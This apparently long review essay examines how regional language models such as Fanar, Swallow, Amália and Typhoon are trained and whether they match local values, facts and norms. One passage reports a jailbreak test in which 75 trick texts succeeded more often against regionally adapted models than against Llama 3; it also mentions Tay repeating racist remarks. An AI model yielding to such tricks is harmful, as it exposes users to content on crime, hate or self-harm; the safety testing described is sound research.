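Fanar's third training run relied heavily on translation. The team took English web pages that a classifier had rated educational, translated them into Arabic with its own translation system, and trained on both versions. It did this to strengthen the link between the two languages and to add formal and technical Arabic, which is scarce online. Translating chemistry pages seems harmless because the facts are the same in both languages, but a translated page of marriage advice would teach the model its English-speaking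 author's views along with good Arabic.

The Qatari team also translated instruction data, then ran what it calls a cultural adaptation pass, which changed cultural references but kept the meaning. Such a step can make a text look local without changing the judgement it expresses. For example, an American answer might advise a student called Emily to choose her own career and ignore her parents' wishes. Changing her name to Aisha and her university to one in Doha would leave the advice the same. The team also filtered its examples for cultural appropriateness, which may have removed some such cases.

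Machine-written answers are now common in all these projects. Swallow's instruction data include GPT-OSS-LMSYS-Chat-1M-Synth, in which, judging by its name, gpt-oss wrote new answers to requests from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Simplício and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 to write many of Amália's Portuguese answers because they found it the best open model for European Portuguese. A Portuguese linguist prepared only 200 entries by hand, which make up about 0.001% of the tokens in Amália's instruction data.

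An answer written by a model can read naturally in the local language and still reflect a foreign company's policy on disputed topics. Amália or Swallow could pick up a stance from answers written by Gemma or gpt-oss, just as a small Llama model probably learned neutrality about immigration from GPT-3.5. The risk hardly matters for mathematics, because developers can check the result. The Qatari team had Chinese Qwen models write out their reasoning in Arabic and kept only the examples that reached the correct answer. Developers have no such check for questions of manners, such as whether a guest should praise a bad meal.

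Native text has weaknesses too. It shows what people publish, which may differ from what they think, and some groups publish much more than others. It also contains local prejudices that a developer may not want a model to learn. But it is the only one of the three kinds of data that can teach a model a local judgement nobody has thought to write into an instruction.

### From a news report to a Sri Lankan example

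Some researchers try to get local judgements into machine-written data by starting from local sources. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) did this for Sri Lanka in *LKValues*. They ran an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 possible values, some from international questionnaires and others suggested with a language model's help. They kept the 40 values that more than half of the 205 respondents endorsed, including hospitality, modesty, patriotism and respect for authority. They then turned news into training examples.

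1. They collected 73,068 Sri Lankan news reports from 2009 to 2023, a period that includes the end of the civil war and the Easter Sunday bombings of 2019.
2. They listed five to ten keywords for each value. Using these, GPT-5-Mini assigned each report the one value it best illustrated, or none. After a second attempt at the unmatched reports, 46,717 had a value.
3. GPT-5-Mini rewrote each of these reports as one or more general situations of a single sentence, and added a short explanation of how the situation supports the value.
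4. The researchers removed duplicates, invalid examples and those they considered contrary to the culture, which left about 150,000.
5. Google Translate turned the examples into Sinhala, with a fixed glossary for the names of the values.

For example, a newspaper might report that villagers cooked for travellers stranded by a flood. The training example would give the situation, "Villagers share their food with strangers stranded by a flood", and the value, "hospitality". The model would have to produce the explanation, perhaps that welcoming and feeding a stranger is a duty in Sri Lankan homes. The researchers trained models on 120,000 such examples, mixed with 50,000 ordinary Sinhala instructions so that the models would not learn to turn every answer into an explanation of values.

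The method ties each example to a real event and to a value that local people endorsed, which most instruction data do not do. The survey is its weakest part. Even if the 205 volunteers had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, so a value with 52% support could easily have less than half in the whole population. Some ethnic and religious groups had few respondents. Tamil speakers could answer the survey, but the training data contain no Tamil.

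GPT-5-Mini, an American model, also made most of the judgements between the survey and the finished example. Three Sri Lankans independently labelled 100 of the reports and agreed closely, with a score of 0.81 where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that people can apply the 40 labels consistently, but does not by itself show that GPT-5-Mini applied them as Sri Lankans would or explained them with the same reasons. In a separate check of 100 finished examples, the same three people also agreed well about whether the situations fitted the values and whether the explanations were adequate.

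Every explanation describes the situation as supporting the value, so the examples never show two values in conflict. Most people everywhere approve of hospitality and respect for authority. Societies differ more over what to do when a guest asks for something illegal or an official gives an unfair order. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not cover such conflicts, and that many of the 40 values are widely shared outside Sri Lanka. A model could therefore learn all the examples without learning much that is distinctively Sri Lankan.

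### Survey answers as training data

For CultureLLM (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues took 50 questions from the World Values Survey and paired each with the typical answer of people from a given culture. They used a language model to reword the questions, which produced more training examples with the same meaning. They then used the examples to train a separate model for each of nine cultures and one model for all nine.

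This method is inexpensive, and the judgements come from large samples of real people. But rewording a question adds no new opinions, so each model still learns only 50 local views. A typical answer also hides disagreement within a country. If half of a country's people choose 1 on a four-point scale and the other half choose 4, the average of 2.5 represents nobody's opinion.

Surveys may also be too abstract. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to complete questionnaires about their values and then say which values mattered most in concrete situations, such as family conflicts. The questionnaire answers predicted these priorities only weakly, and the same person's priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Someone who values honesty in general may still put harmony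 first at a relative's dinner table, and a model that has learned only the general answer would probably misjudge that situation.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether language models could stand in for the participants. Telling a model which culture to represent brought its answers closer to the community's, but the model's answers varied less than people's and were closer to those of some subgroups than others. Using machine-written "local opinions" could therefore make a regional model's training data less varied than the opinions of people in the region.

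### Who supplies the preferences

Preference data could correct some of these faults, because the raters can be local. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models on ratings from native speakers. They rated more than 30,000 answers, some written by people and some by models, to about 3,500 questions on Arab, Chinese and Japanese culture. A modest number of these ratings improved the models' answers about culture more than a larger set of general preference data did. Models that started with more knowledge of a culture improved more, so good ratings could not make up for missing knowledge.

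A rating still does not show why a person preferred an answer. Yao and colleagues point out that raters may choose the more fluent, accurate or helpful answer even if they share the values expressed in the other. Two people may also prefer the same answer for opposite reasons. The researchers therefore asked participants to state their priorities before responding. This takes more work per question, but developers then know which judgement to carry over to a new situation.

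The regional projects mostly rely on models for this stage. The Qatari team used some data from people, including records of answers that Fanar's users had disliked. It paired each of these with a better answer from its system for machine-written data. It also used models without safety training to write deliberately unsuitable answers, which served as rejected examples. Five models from American, Chinese and Canadian companies scored the machine-written data, and the team kept a pair only if the two answers' scores differed by at least one point. The choice of better answers therefore depended heavily on foreign models.

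The same team trained a separate filter, FanarGuard, which scores requests and answers for both harm and cultural fit from 1 to 5. Its training data contain 468,000 examples, and models produced the ones about culture from descriptions of regional sensitivities. Abbas and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two scores with answers that are safe but culturally unsuitable:

- A user whose parents disapprove of their lifestyle asks whether to move away, and the model replies that they may distance themselves for the sake of their mental health.
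- A user asks for a Caribbean cake, and the recipe includes rum.
- A user asks about sex before marriage, and the model calls it a personal choice if both people consent.

A request for a song in the style of the Quran falls into the unsafe category, as does one for fake antivirus software that steals data. These labels fit conservative Muslim norms, but Arabic speakers also include millions of Christians and secular people who would see nothing wrong with the cake. Even the people who rated answers for cultural fit differed from one another by 0.8 points on average. A single score for the whole Arabic-speaking world can hide the view of a smaller group, as can a majority vote among raters from two regions.

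Amália's preference data are mainly about quality. Simplício and colleagues had Amália write 32 answers to each of 200,000 requests, scored the answers with another model, and paired the best with the worst. Training on these pairs made Amália worse at mathematics and at following instructions, so they added pairs in which a strong model had written the preferred answer and a very small one the rejected answer. Such pairs teach a model to be clear and correct. They probably do little to change its views, because standard preference data rarely alter a model's stance unless the two answers express different views. But the 478,000 pairs also include a safety set designed for Portuguese culture, which is more likely to reflect local judgements.

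AI Singapore replaced preference pairs with a teacher. The regional model writes an answer, and a much larger NVIDIA model calculates how probable it would have found each token. Training then reduces the difference between the two models, which the developers measure as

D = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the regional model gives to token x and q(x) is the probability that the teacher gives to it. D is zero when the two agree. It is large when the regional model favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

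Suppose the regional model has learned from Indonesian text to begin 60% of its refusals with an indirect apology, while the teacher would do so in 10% and otherwise refuse directly. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.75, and training lowers it by making the apology rarer. The teacher is used to improve reasoning and general skill. It may also handle Indonesian manners well, but where it does not, this stage would weaken local habits that the earlier stages taught. AI Singapore reduces this risk somewhat by training on its own regional examples at the same time. However, it then merges the weights with those of NVIDIA's finished models, which brings the result closer to those models again.

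In its last training stage, Swallow solves mathematics problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This requires no judgements of acceptability, so raters' manners and politics don't influence the stage. Swallow's standards for what is polite or offensive in Japanese must come mainly from the Japanese text it was trained on, the answers gpt-oss generated for it, and whatever gpt-oss had learned before the project began.

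## Whether regional models match the people they are built for

The argument for regional models depends on the assumption that training a model on regionally chosen data makes its judgements match those of local people. They may not match if the data contain too few local judgements, or if the model is smaller and less capable than its foreign competitors. The hypothesis to test is therefore that, of two equally large and capable models, the one trained on regionally chosen data agrees more with the people of the region.

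### What a fair test needs

A researcher could test whether regional data improves a model's agreement with local people by giving two copies of a general model the same amount of further training, one on regional data and the other on general data. The effect of the regional data is the difference between the two copies' agreement with local people. Comparing the regional copy only with the original model would confuse this effect with that of extra training, which can improve or damage a model. Waight and colleagues used a design of this kind when they trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news and, separately, on ordinary Chinese web pages.

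Developers rarely publish a copy like C. A weaker check is whether R improved on G more for its own country than for others.

The test also needs enough local raters to show how far they agree with one another, because no model can match a community much better than one half of the community matches the other. It should cover several kinds of judgement, since a model may know a country's history well and still misjudge what people there find rude. It should also include G's answers to a prompt that names the country, in case that one instruction works as well as a regional model. Each of the main studies so far meets only some of these conditions.

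### Exam questions about six countries

Chae and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 on 787 multiple-choice questions about the United States, France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Norway, each in the country's own language. The questions came mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. One question was which of four festivals was not a main holiday of Korea's Joseon dynasty. Most models did well on the American and French questions, so the table shows the percentage of correct answers for the other four countries. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

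| Model | Developer's country | Size | China | South Korea | Thailand | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | Undisclosed | 82 | 88 | 73 | 95 |
| Mistral | France | 123 | 68 | 57 | 56 | 81 |
| Qwen2 | China | 72 | 85 | 56 | 64 | 74 |
| HyperClovaX | South Korea | Undisclosed | 54 | 72 | 47 | 61 |
| Llama 3 | United States | 8 | 46 | 38 | 47 | 62 |
| Ministral | France | 8 | 55 | 34 | 35 | 53 |
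| Qwen2 | China | 7 | 85 | 43 | 48 | 57 |
| Exaone 3 | South Korea | 7.8 | 53 | 45 | 39 | 46 |
| Typhoon | Thailand | 8 | 47 | 36 | 46 | 61 |
| Nordic | Sweden | 8 | 30 | 23 | 22 | 61 |

Of these four countries, only China had a home-grown model in first place. GPT-4o beat HyperClovaX by 16 percentage points on South Korea and Typhoon by 27 on Thailand, but it may also be a much larger model. Typhoon and Nordic can be compared more closely with the small Llama 3 model in the table, because their developers built both from it. Typhoon answered about three fewer of the 227 Thai questions correctly than Llama 3 did, and Nordic one fewer of the 101 Norwegian ones. Typhoon fell slightly further behind when the Thai questions about general mathematics and science were excluded, scoring 50.9% against Llama 3's 53.7%.

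Nordic's scores fell by about 16 points on average for the other five countries, but by only one point for Norway. Its training on Nordic languages seems to have protected what Llama had learned about Norway while damaging much of the rest. This counts as an effect of regional data by the weaker test, but it does not help a Norwegian user, who would have done just as well with Llama. Typhoon's scores for other countries hardly changed, so it does not show even a relative gain.

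Across all ten models, average accuracy was 77.3% on questions about the home country and 65.0% on the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the calculation did not adjust for differences in exam difficulty. Chae and colleagues conclude that local origin alone does not guarantee that a model understands a country. The scores support this, but they measure what a model knows about a country, which does not show whether it shares the views of people there.

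### Local customs and safety

In the same study, 15 native speakers also rated the models' writing without knowing which model had produced it. The models answered five questions about customs in each country, such as how to greet people or what to wear to a wedding, and continued a passage from a well-known local novel. The raters scored each text from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how well it fitted local norms.

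The Korean models did fairly well. For its answers about customs, Exaone scored 4.0 on local norms, compared with 3.4 for the small Qwen2 and 2.3 for Llama 3, though it still recommended traditional dress for guests at a Korean wedding, who do not normally wear it. HyperClovaX scored below GPT-4o for its answers (4.3 against 4.8) but above it for its stories (4.7 against 4.3). Typhoon wrote much more fluent Thai than Llama, scoring 3.0 against 1.0, but its answers fitted Thai norms slightly less well, at 3.0 against 3.5. Nordic scored 1.8 on Norwegian norms, below Llama's 2.9. Each country had only two or three raters, so a gap of half a point means little. Typhoon's two-point lead in fluency is more reliable, and suggests that training in a language can improve a model's writing without improving how well its answers fit local norms.

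Adapting a model can also make it less safe. Chae and colleagues wrote ten requests that a model should handle with care or refuse, on subjects such as crime, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They combined each with 75 texts designed to trick a model into complying. The attacks succeeded against Llama 3 in 15.6% of attempts, and two to three times as often against Typhoon and Nordic. The success rate ranged from 32.2% to 73.6% among models from smaller companies that mainly serve a domestic market.

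The regional content of the training data may not be the cause. Earlier research cited in the study found that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the developer does not intend it. The study used only one method of attack, so the exact rates may differ for other methods. Still, the comparison with Llama gives developers a good reason to repeat safety tests after adapting a model.

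### Values in four Asian countries

Regional training might affect a model's values more than its exam results. Yao and colleagues compared models with people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, using local firms to recruit at least 150 participants in each country. They chose people with long experience of the culture, judging by nationality, residence, language and family background, and sought a spread of ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. Participants answered the questionnaires once for themselves and once as they thought most people in their culture would.

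One questionnaire measures ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. The researchers averaged each person's answers for each value, on a scale from 0 to 5, and subtracted the person's mean across all ten values. The result shows which values matter more to that person than others. The distance between two groups is then

D(G, H) = (1/10) Σ |Gⱼ − Hⱼ|,

where Gⱼ and Hⱼ are the two groups' average scores for value j. The distance between countries was 0.354 on average, and the distance between demographic groups within a country was 0.306. Chance probably inflates the second figure somewhat, because the demographic groups are smaller. Still, a model that matched one age group perfectly could be almost as far from another age group in the same country as from people abroad.

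Yao and colleagues tested three kinds of model:

- General models, including recent versions of GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen.
- Regional models: LLM-jp and Swallow from Japan, EXAONE and A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION from Singapore.
- Adapted models, made by training a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on data about one country. The data came from existing collections, such as the World Values Survey and CARE.

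On the questionnaire about basic values, all three kinds of model came closer to local people when the prompt named a culture or described a person from it. But all three remained further from the full group of participants than random subsets of that group were. This is a demanding standard, because the people in each subset are also in the full group. On the open-ended questions, such prompts did not consistently help.

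The study does not report an advantage for the regional models, but it was not designed to isolate the effect of regional data. Four of the five regional models have between 20 and 33 billion weights, while the general Qwen model has 397 billion. The researchers also did not test gpt-oss, the model Swallow's developers started from. If Swallow matched Japanese values better than gpt-oss did, that would be much stronger evidence for regional training than any comparison with GPT or Grok.

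The models' answers were usually closer to what participants thought their society expected than to what they themselves valued. The models matched adults under 45 better than older adults, and in Singapore matched people of Chinese, Malay and Indian background better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

Participants ranked their values before answering questions about concrete situations, and these rankings might make better training data. According to a language model used as a judge, 95.3% of the answers were consistent with the participant's chosen values, and 34.9% clearly followed the participant's ranking. When the researchers swapped the top two values, these figures fell to 84.5% and 12.5%, so the ranking contains information that an unranked list would omit.

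Yao and colleagues examined comments in which users in the PRISM dataset explained why they preferred one chatbot reply to another, to see how often ordinary preferences reflect values. Even in conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. The researchers did not train a model on the ranked values, so nobody yet knows whether such a model would match local people better.

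### Knowing the language without knowing the country

A model that gives a wrong answer about Nigeria in Yorùbá, one of the country's main languages, may not understand the language well enough or may not know the fact. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi et al., 2026) separates the two problems. Native speakers wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate, in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and translated them into English. The researchers asked eight models each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in all five languages.

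When asked in English, the models correctly answered roughly 50% of the questions about the United States, 49% about the United Kingdom and 20% about Nigeria. Language cannot explain that gap of about 30 points. Asking in Yorùbá lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points for the other two countries, probably because the models started with more knowledge of those two countries.

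The researchers also kept the questions in a Nigerian language and let the models answer in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points, so writing the answers was not the main problem. The models may have had trouble understanding the questions, but their low scores in English show that they lacked most of the facts anyway.

Two of the eight models were versions of the small Llama 3 model adapted to African languages. The table compares their scores on the Nigerian questions with those of four general models. Each figure is the percentage correct out of 100 questions.

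| Model | Size (billions of weights) | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Undisclosed | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Undisclosed | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| N-ATLaS | 8 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

N-ATLaS, which Nigeria's government helped to develop, was trained on about 200,000 example requests and answers in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. It averaged 9.2% in the four Nigerian languages, the same as Qwen3, which is about 30 times larger. Mistral Large 3, which is more than 80 times larger than N-ATLaS, averaged 6.2%. But GPT-5.6 averaged 27.0%. AfroLlama, whose training included no Igbo, answered none of the Igbo questions correctly.

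Afolabi and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to Nigerian languages does not give it Nigerian knowledge. The low scores suggest this, but the researchers did not test the original Llama 3, so they cannot show how much N-ATLaS gained from the adaptation. It may have gained a few points.

The result also applies to a narrow kind of fact, since 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 in English about all 54 African countries, it correctly answered 95.8% of questions on culture and 97.7% of those on politics, but only 26.0% of those on statistics. They suspect that models learn few official figures because these appear mostly in tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. A developer who chose pages only by language would also miss these tables. Adding them to the training data, or letting a general model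 look them up, would address the problem more directly.

### Cultural errors that model judges miss

Many researchers use one language model to judge another's answers. *JuICE* (2026), by researchers from KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, tests how well such judges notice cultural and linguistic errors. The researchers collected 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice that three models had written for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two language models independently marked passages that seemed wrong. The researchers kept the 7,470 errors that were confirmed by every native speaker who checked them. In all, 44 native speakers took part.

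Some of the errors are subtle details that would strike a local reader as odd without being false. One story set in Bangladesh places a character in a coffee shop rather than the roadside tea stall a local reader would expect. A story set in Indonesia describes jasmine as a pleasant smell of the city, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

The researchers then asked ten models to find the errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it marked matched a confirmed error, for an F1 score of 0.51. The 46% figure may be too low, because the native speakers did not check the new passages that the models marked. The share of errors found is a safer measure, and it varied by type of error. The six best models found 38 to 69% of plain factual mistakes about a culture, but only 19 to 31% of cases in which an answer left out essential local context.

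Giving one judge definitions and examples of each type of error raised its F1 score only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.44. The native speakers came mostly from universities, so older or less educated people might have marked different errors, and the judges might not have matched those any better.

This weakness does not affect the exam scores, the native speakers' ratings or the questionnaire comparison of values, because none of them relies on a model's opinion of an answer. In the Nigerian study, Claude Opus 5 graded every answer, including its own, and no person checked its grades. But it only had to compare each answer with a reference answer, usually an official figure, which is much easier than noticing what a story about Dhaka has left out. The weakness matters more for the finding that answers followed participants' ranked values, because a language model had to interpret both the values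 and the answers.

Using models as judges can also affect how regional models turn out. Fanar's developers, for example, used scores from other models to select preference data. If those scores don't penalise answers that lack local context, training will do little to correct the omission.

### Data and model size

Alibaba's two Qwen2 models suggest how much size matters, since the company probably trained them on similar data. In the exam study, the model with 72 billion weights scored 13 points higher than the one with 7 billion on South Korea, 16 points higher on Thailand and 17 points higher on Norway. Typhoon and Nordic, the only two regional models that can be compared with their starting models, did no better than those models on the places they were built for. For a country that is not a developer's main concern, a larger general model therefore seems a better choice than a small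 adapted one, at least for knowledge.

On China, however, both Qwen2 models scored 85.3%, slightly above GPT-4o. The larger model was ten times the size of the smaller one but did no better, presumably because even the small model had learned from plenty of Chinese text. But the Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public test that Alibaba also used to evaluate Qwen2, so the company may instead have tuned its models for such questions, or the training text may have included some of them.

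A later pair of models provides similar evidence from South Korea. Exaone 3.5, with 32 billion weights, scored 75.2% on the Korean questions, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored 73.0%, a difference of about three questions. But Exaone trailed Llama by 5 to 26 points on each of the other five countries, so something specific to Korea must have made up for its smaller size and weaker general skill. Korean training data are the most likely cause, although these questions were public too.

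Alibaba and LG, the maker of Exaone, trained their own models, while the developers of Typhoon and Nordic adapted an American one. Regional data may therefore have more effect when they make up a large part of pretraining than when a developer adds them later. If so, the many projects that adapt existing models to save money would be at a disadvantage. But four models are too few to establish this, and Alibaba and LG also have more computing power and engineers than most national projects.

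This evidence is almost entirely about what models know. No one has yet published a comparison of values between a regional model, its starting model and a copy of the starting model trained equally long on general text. Part of this comparison would be fairly easy to run in Japan, where gpt-oss and Swallow are both available and Yao and colleagues have already collected the human answers.

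## Whether a model should follow local judgement

If researchers ran the comparison in Japan and found that Swallow's values were closer to Japanese people's than gpt-oss's were, this would suggest that regional data can bring a model closer to local opinion. Whether developers should do this would still depend on premise 3 of the argument for regional models, that a model should evaluate statements as the people it serves do. That premise is much easier to defend for manners than for matters of fact.

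### The same answer in every language, or the local one

Cross-linguistic consistency (giving the same judgement in every language) and folk consistency (matching the judgement of each language's ordinary speakers) conflict only where speakers of different languages disagree. Mizumoto and colleagues studied such a conflict in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, using two stories about knowing how to do something. In one, a person who has never skied studies textbooks and videos about skiing. In the other, a person gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training.

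Mizumoto had asked English and Japanese speakers whether these people know how to ski and how to sing. In mid-2024, the team asked four chatbots the same questions five times in each language, and five more times if the answers varied. The table shows how often people and chatbots said yes.

| | Skiing, English | Skiing, Japanese | Singing, English | Singing, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
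| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The English and Japanese speakers read the same facts about the skier and the singer. Mizumoto and colleagues think their answers differed because the Japanese phrase for "know how" concerns how one should do something, rather than whether one is able to. They find a cultural explanation less likely because it would have to account for two large effects in opposite directions.

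ChatGPT and Claude answered consistently across languages, but they contradicted most Japanese speakers about skiing and most English speakers about singing. ChatGPT answered yes to three easier questions in both languages, so it was not simply answering no to everything. Copilot agreed with the majority in all four cases, but it did not give the expected answer to a similar Japanese story about swimming. Gemini's answers about singing were the opposite of most people's.

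Copilot and ChatGPT used the same model, GPT-4o, so the researchers suspect that Microsoft and OpenAI trained their chatbots towards different norms. They admit that the difference may be a by-product of other training, and Copilot's later behaviour supports that explanation. When the researchers pointed out that Copilot had answered differently in the other language, it conceded the inconsistency but corrected itself in different ways in different chats. A chatbot trained for folk consistency should have defended both answers. Only Gemini ever did this, three times and always in Japanese. Newer systems have replaced all four chatbots, but the developers of the new ones still have to choose between the two norms.

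A developer could also fit answers to the user instead of the language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) argues that a model should not change its stance on a cultural topic just because the user has switched languages. A Mexican who asks about wedding customs in English still lives with Mexican customs. But consistency alone is not enough, because a model that always gave this user the typical American answer would also be consistent. Fitting answers to the user makes sense for customs, but it does not help with "know how", where the right answer depends on which language's word the user chose.

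### Why local belief cannot make a claim true

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose standards for what AI systems may state as fact. They distinguish two properties:

- A system is truthful if, for every statement S, it states S only if S is true.
- A system is honest if, for every statement S, it states S only if it believes S.

Neither definition refers to what listeners believe, so a truthful system must not state a false claim even in a country where most people accept it.

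Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard, partly because nobody has a reliable way to find out what a model believes. Honesty also leaves a loophole, because a system rewarded in training for stating a falsehood can remain honest by coming to believe it. One-sided regional data could have this effect. After training on articles scripted by the Chinese government, Llama 2 described China as a democracy. If a model can have beliefs at all, this one might pass a test of honesty, but a test of truthfulness would check its statement against how China is governed.

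No system can avoid every error, so the proposed standard is to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. On questions that experts cannot settle, such as how minimum wages affect employment, a model could express almost any view with suitable caveats but would be penalised for overconfidence. A model for Russian users could therefore discuss Popov first and at greater length, as long as it did not present his invention of radio as settled.

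Users seem to want accuracy. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that truthfulness was the value people requested most often, yet they sometimes picked the answer with more errors. A developer who trains a model on local ratings could therefore make it less accurate than local people say they want. For factual questions, checking answers against evidence would be better than asking raters which one they prefer.

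Evans and colleagues worry that whoever judges the truth of a model's statements could come under political control. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, and their errors could last for years if their rulings served as precedents or helped to select automated judges. To reduce this risk, they suggest that judges rely on evidence rather than precedent, and that several bodies, or a decentralised one, share the work. They also think a system should be free to contradict the official view if it makes clear that it is doing so. They regard a ban on expressing an opinion, even with caveats, as a warning sign.

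Applying premise 3 to truth would make capture easier. If the standard were what people in a country believe, a government that controls schools and news could change the standard by changing their beliefs, without needing to appoint the judges.

A company or a powerful state could also take control of a single worldwide standard. Foreign judges may know too little about a country to recognise a true statement about it. These are good reasons to consult local experts and records when checking a model, but not to treat a claim as true because most local people believe it.

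### When both groups are right

However, some differences may lie in what words mean. Evans and colleagues use a minimal idea of truth, on which the statement "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. If Mizumoto and colleagues are right about "know how", the English sentence "She knows how to ski" is false of the person with the textbooks, while its standard Japanese translation is true. A truthful model would then have to give different answers in the two languages, so in such cases truthfulness itself requires folk consistency.

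*'Oval' is not a word of mine* (2025), by the philosopher Daniel Dohrn, gives a reason to think that this defence has limits. Dohrn asks whether speakers of two languages could disagree about an independent fact without either side being mistaken. If there is such a fact, one side seems to be wrong about it, and if there is none, they do not disagree about how the world is. His best candidate for an exception is an imaginary people whose word for "oval" applies to eggs but never to curves in geometry, but he doubts that even this disagreement is both factual and faultless.

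Many other disputes are only verbal. Dohrn borrows the example of a purist who reserves the word "martini" for a few cocktails and a student who uses it for almost anything in a V-shaped glass. The two can disagree about whether a drink is a martini while agreeing completely about what is in it.

A developer can look for verbal disputes by restating a claim without the disputed word. English and Japanese speakers should agree that the person has read about skiing and has never skied, so each group can be right in its own language. But the language of the question does not affect who governs Crimea or who has legal title to it. If people disagree about the legal title, either at least one side is wrong or the law does not settle the matter.

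Models that translate need extra care, because a correct translation can turn a true sentence into a false one. Dohrn suggests adding a short explanation of how the other language uses the word. For example, if a Japanese reference letter states that an applicant knows how to ski, the model could add that the Japanese phrase may describe someone who has learned the technique but has never skied.

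### Facts and customs in medical advice

Medical questions often mix facts that are the same everywhere, such as how a drug works, with practices that vary between countries, such as guidelines. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), by Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, describes two camps among researchers. One treats any difference between a model's answers in different languages as an error, and the other thinks that good answers may depend on the patient's culture. To estimate the risk of fractures from osteoporosis, for example, American doctors use a tool with about ten variables, while doctors in German-speaking countries use one with more than fifty.

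Tests that ignore such differences can give good answers low scores. Bui and colleagues cite a study of a chatbot that gave health advice to women in India. A test based on American norms marked down the chatbot's dietary advice because the fish it named were not on a list for the American market.

The researchers asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether they preferred models to adapt answers to culture or to give the same answer in every language. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country favoured adapting. Medical professionals were divided, with 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States preferring consistency. Language technology researchers were also divided. When eleven language models answered as medical professionals, they chose consistency 84% of the time, compared with 54% for real medical professionals, so developers should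 not rely on models to predict what medical professionals want.

Survey respondents had to choose one principle for all medical questions, although many might reasonably want facts to be the same everywhere and guidelines to vary by place. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes general facts, which have one correct answer, from questions tied to a culture or place, which may need several.

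Much of the conflict disappears when the question includes the information its answer depends on, such as the country. If "At what age should I have this test?" is changed to "At what age do German guidelines recommend this test?", the correct answer is the same in every language. Traditional medicine is harder, because some supporters of adaptation want answers to draw on it where patients use it. A model can accurately report what traditional practitioners recommend, but whether a remedy works does not depend on the patient's nationality. Bui and colleagues found no study that tested which approach leads patients to better decisions.

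### From what people accept to what a model should accept

Local judgement has more authority over acceptability than over truth. Whether a remark is rude depends largely on how people take it, so if nearly everyone in a country finds it insulting, a model that labels it harmless there is wrong. But a survey alone cannot settle whether the model should make the remark itself or advise a user to make it, because facts about what people think do not entail conclusions about what anyone should do.

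In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker illustrate the mistake with the inference that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The argument for regional models avoids this mistake, because premise 3 is a claim about what models should do. But Kim and colleagues reject a very similar premise, that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

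Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, was soon repeating racist and misogynistic remarks. Following local values could cause similar problems in self-driving cars. The Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident, collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries, and researchers used them to estimate each region's values. If people in a region cared less about the lives of an ethnic minority, a car that followed their values would give those lives less weight. The designers could leave ethnicity out of the questions, but they would then be making their own ethical choice instead of following local values.

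Collecting more data gives a more precise measure of what people chose, but it does not show which choices a model should copy. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a recorded preference may express anything from a deep commitment to a passing whim.

The best practical reason to follow local judgement is that it makes a model more useful. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how well three models' answers fitted documented norms in five English-speaking countries and 70 others. When the models wrote freely, their answers fitted the English-speaking countries better by 22 to 26 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when they chose between given answers, so they could often pick out the right norm but failed to apply it in their own writing. The gap nearly closed when the prompt named the country and stated the norm. Users elsewhere therefore have to explain their customs to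 get equally good answers, while American or Australian users don't have to.

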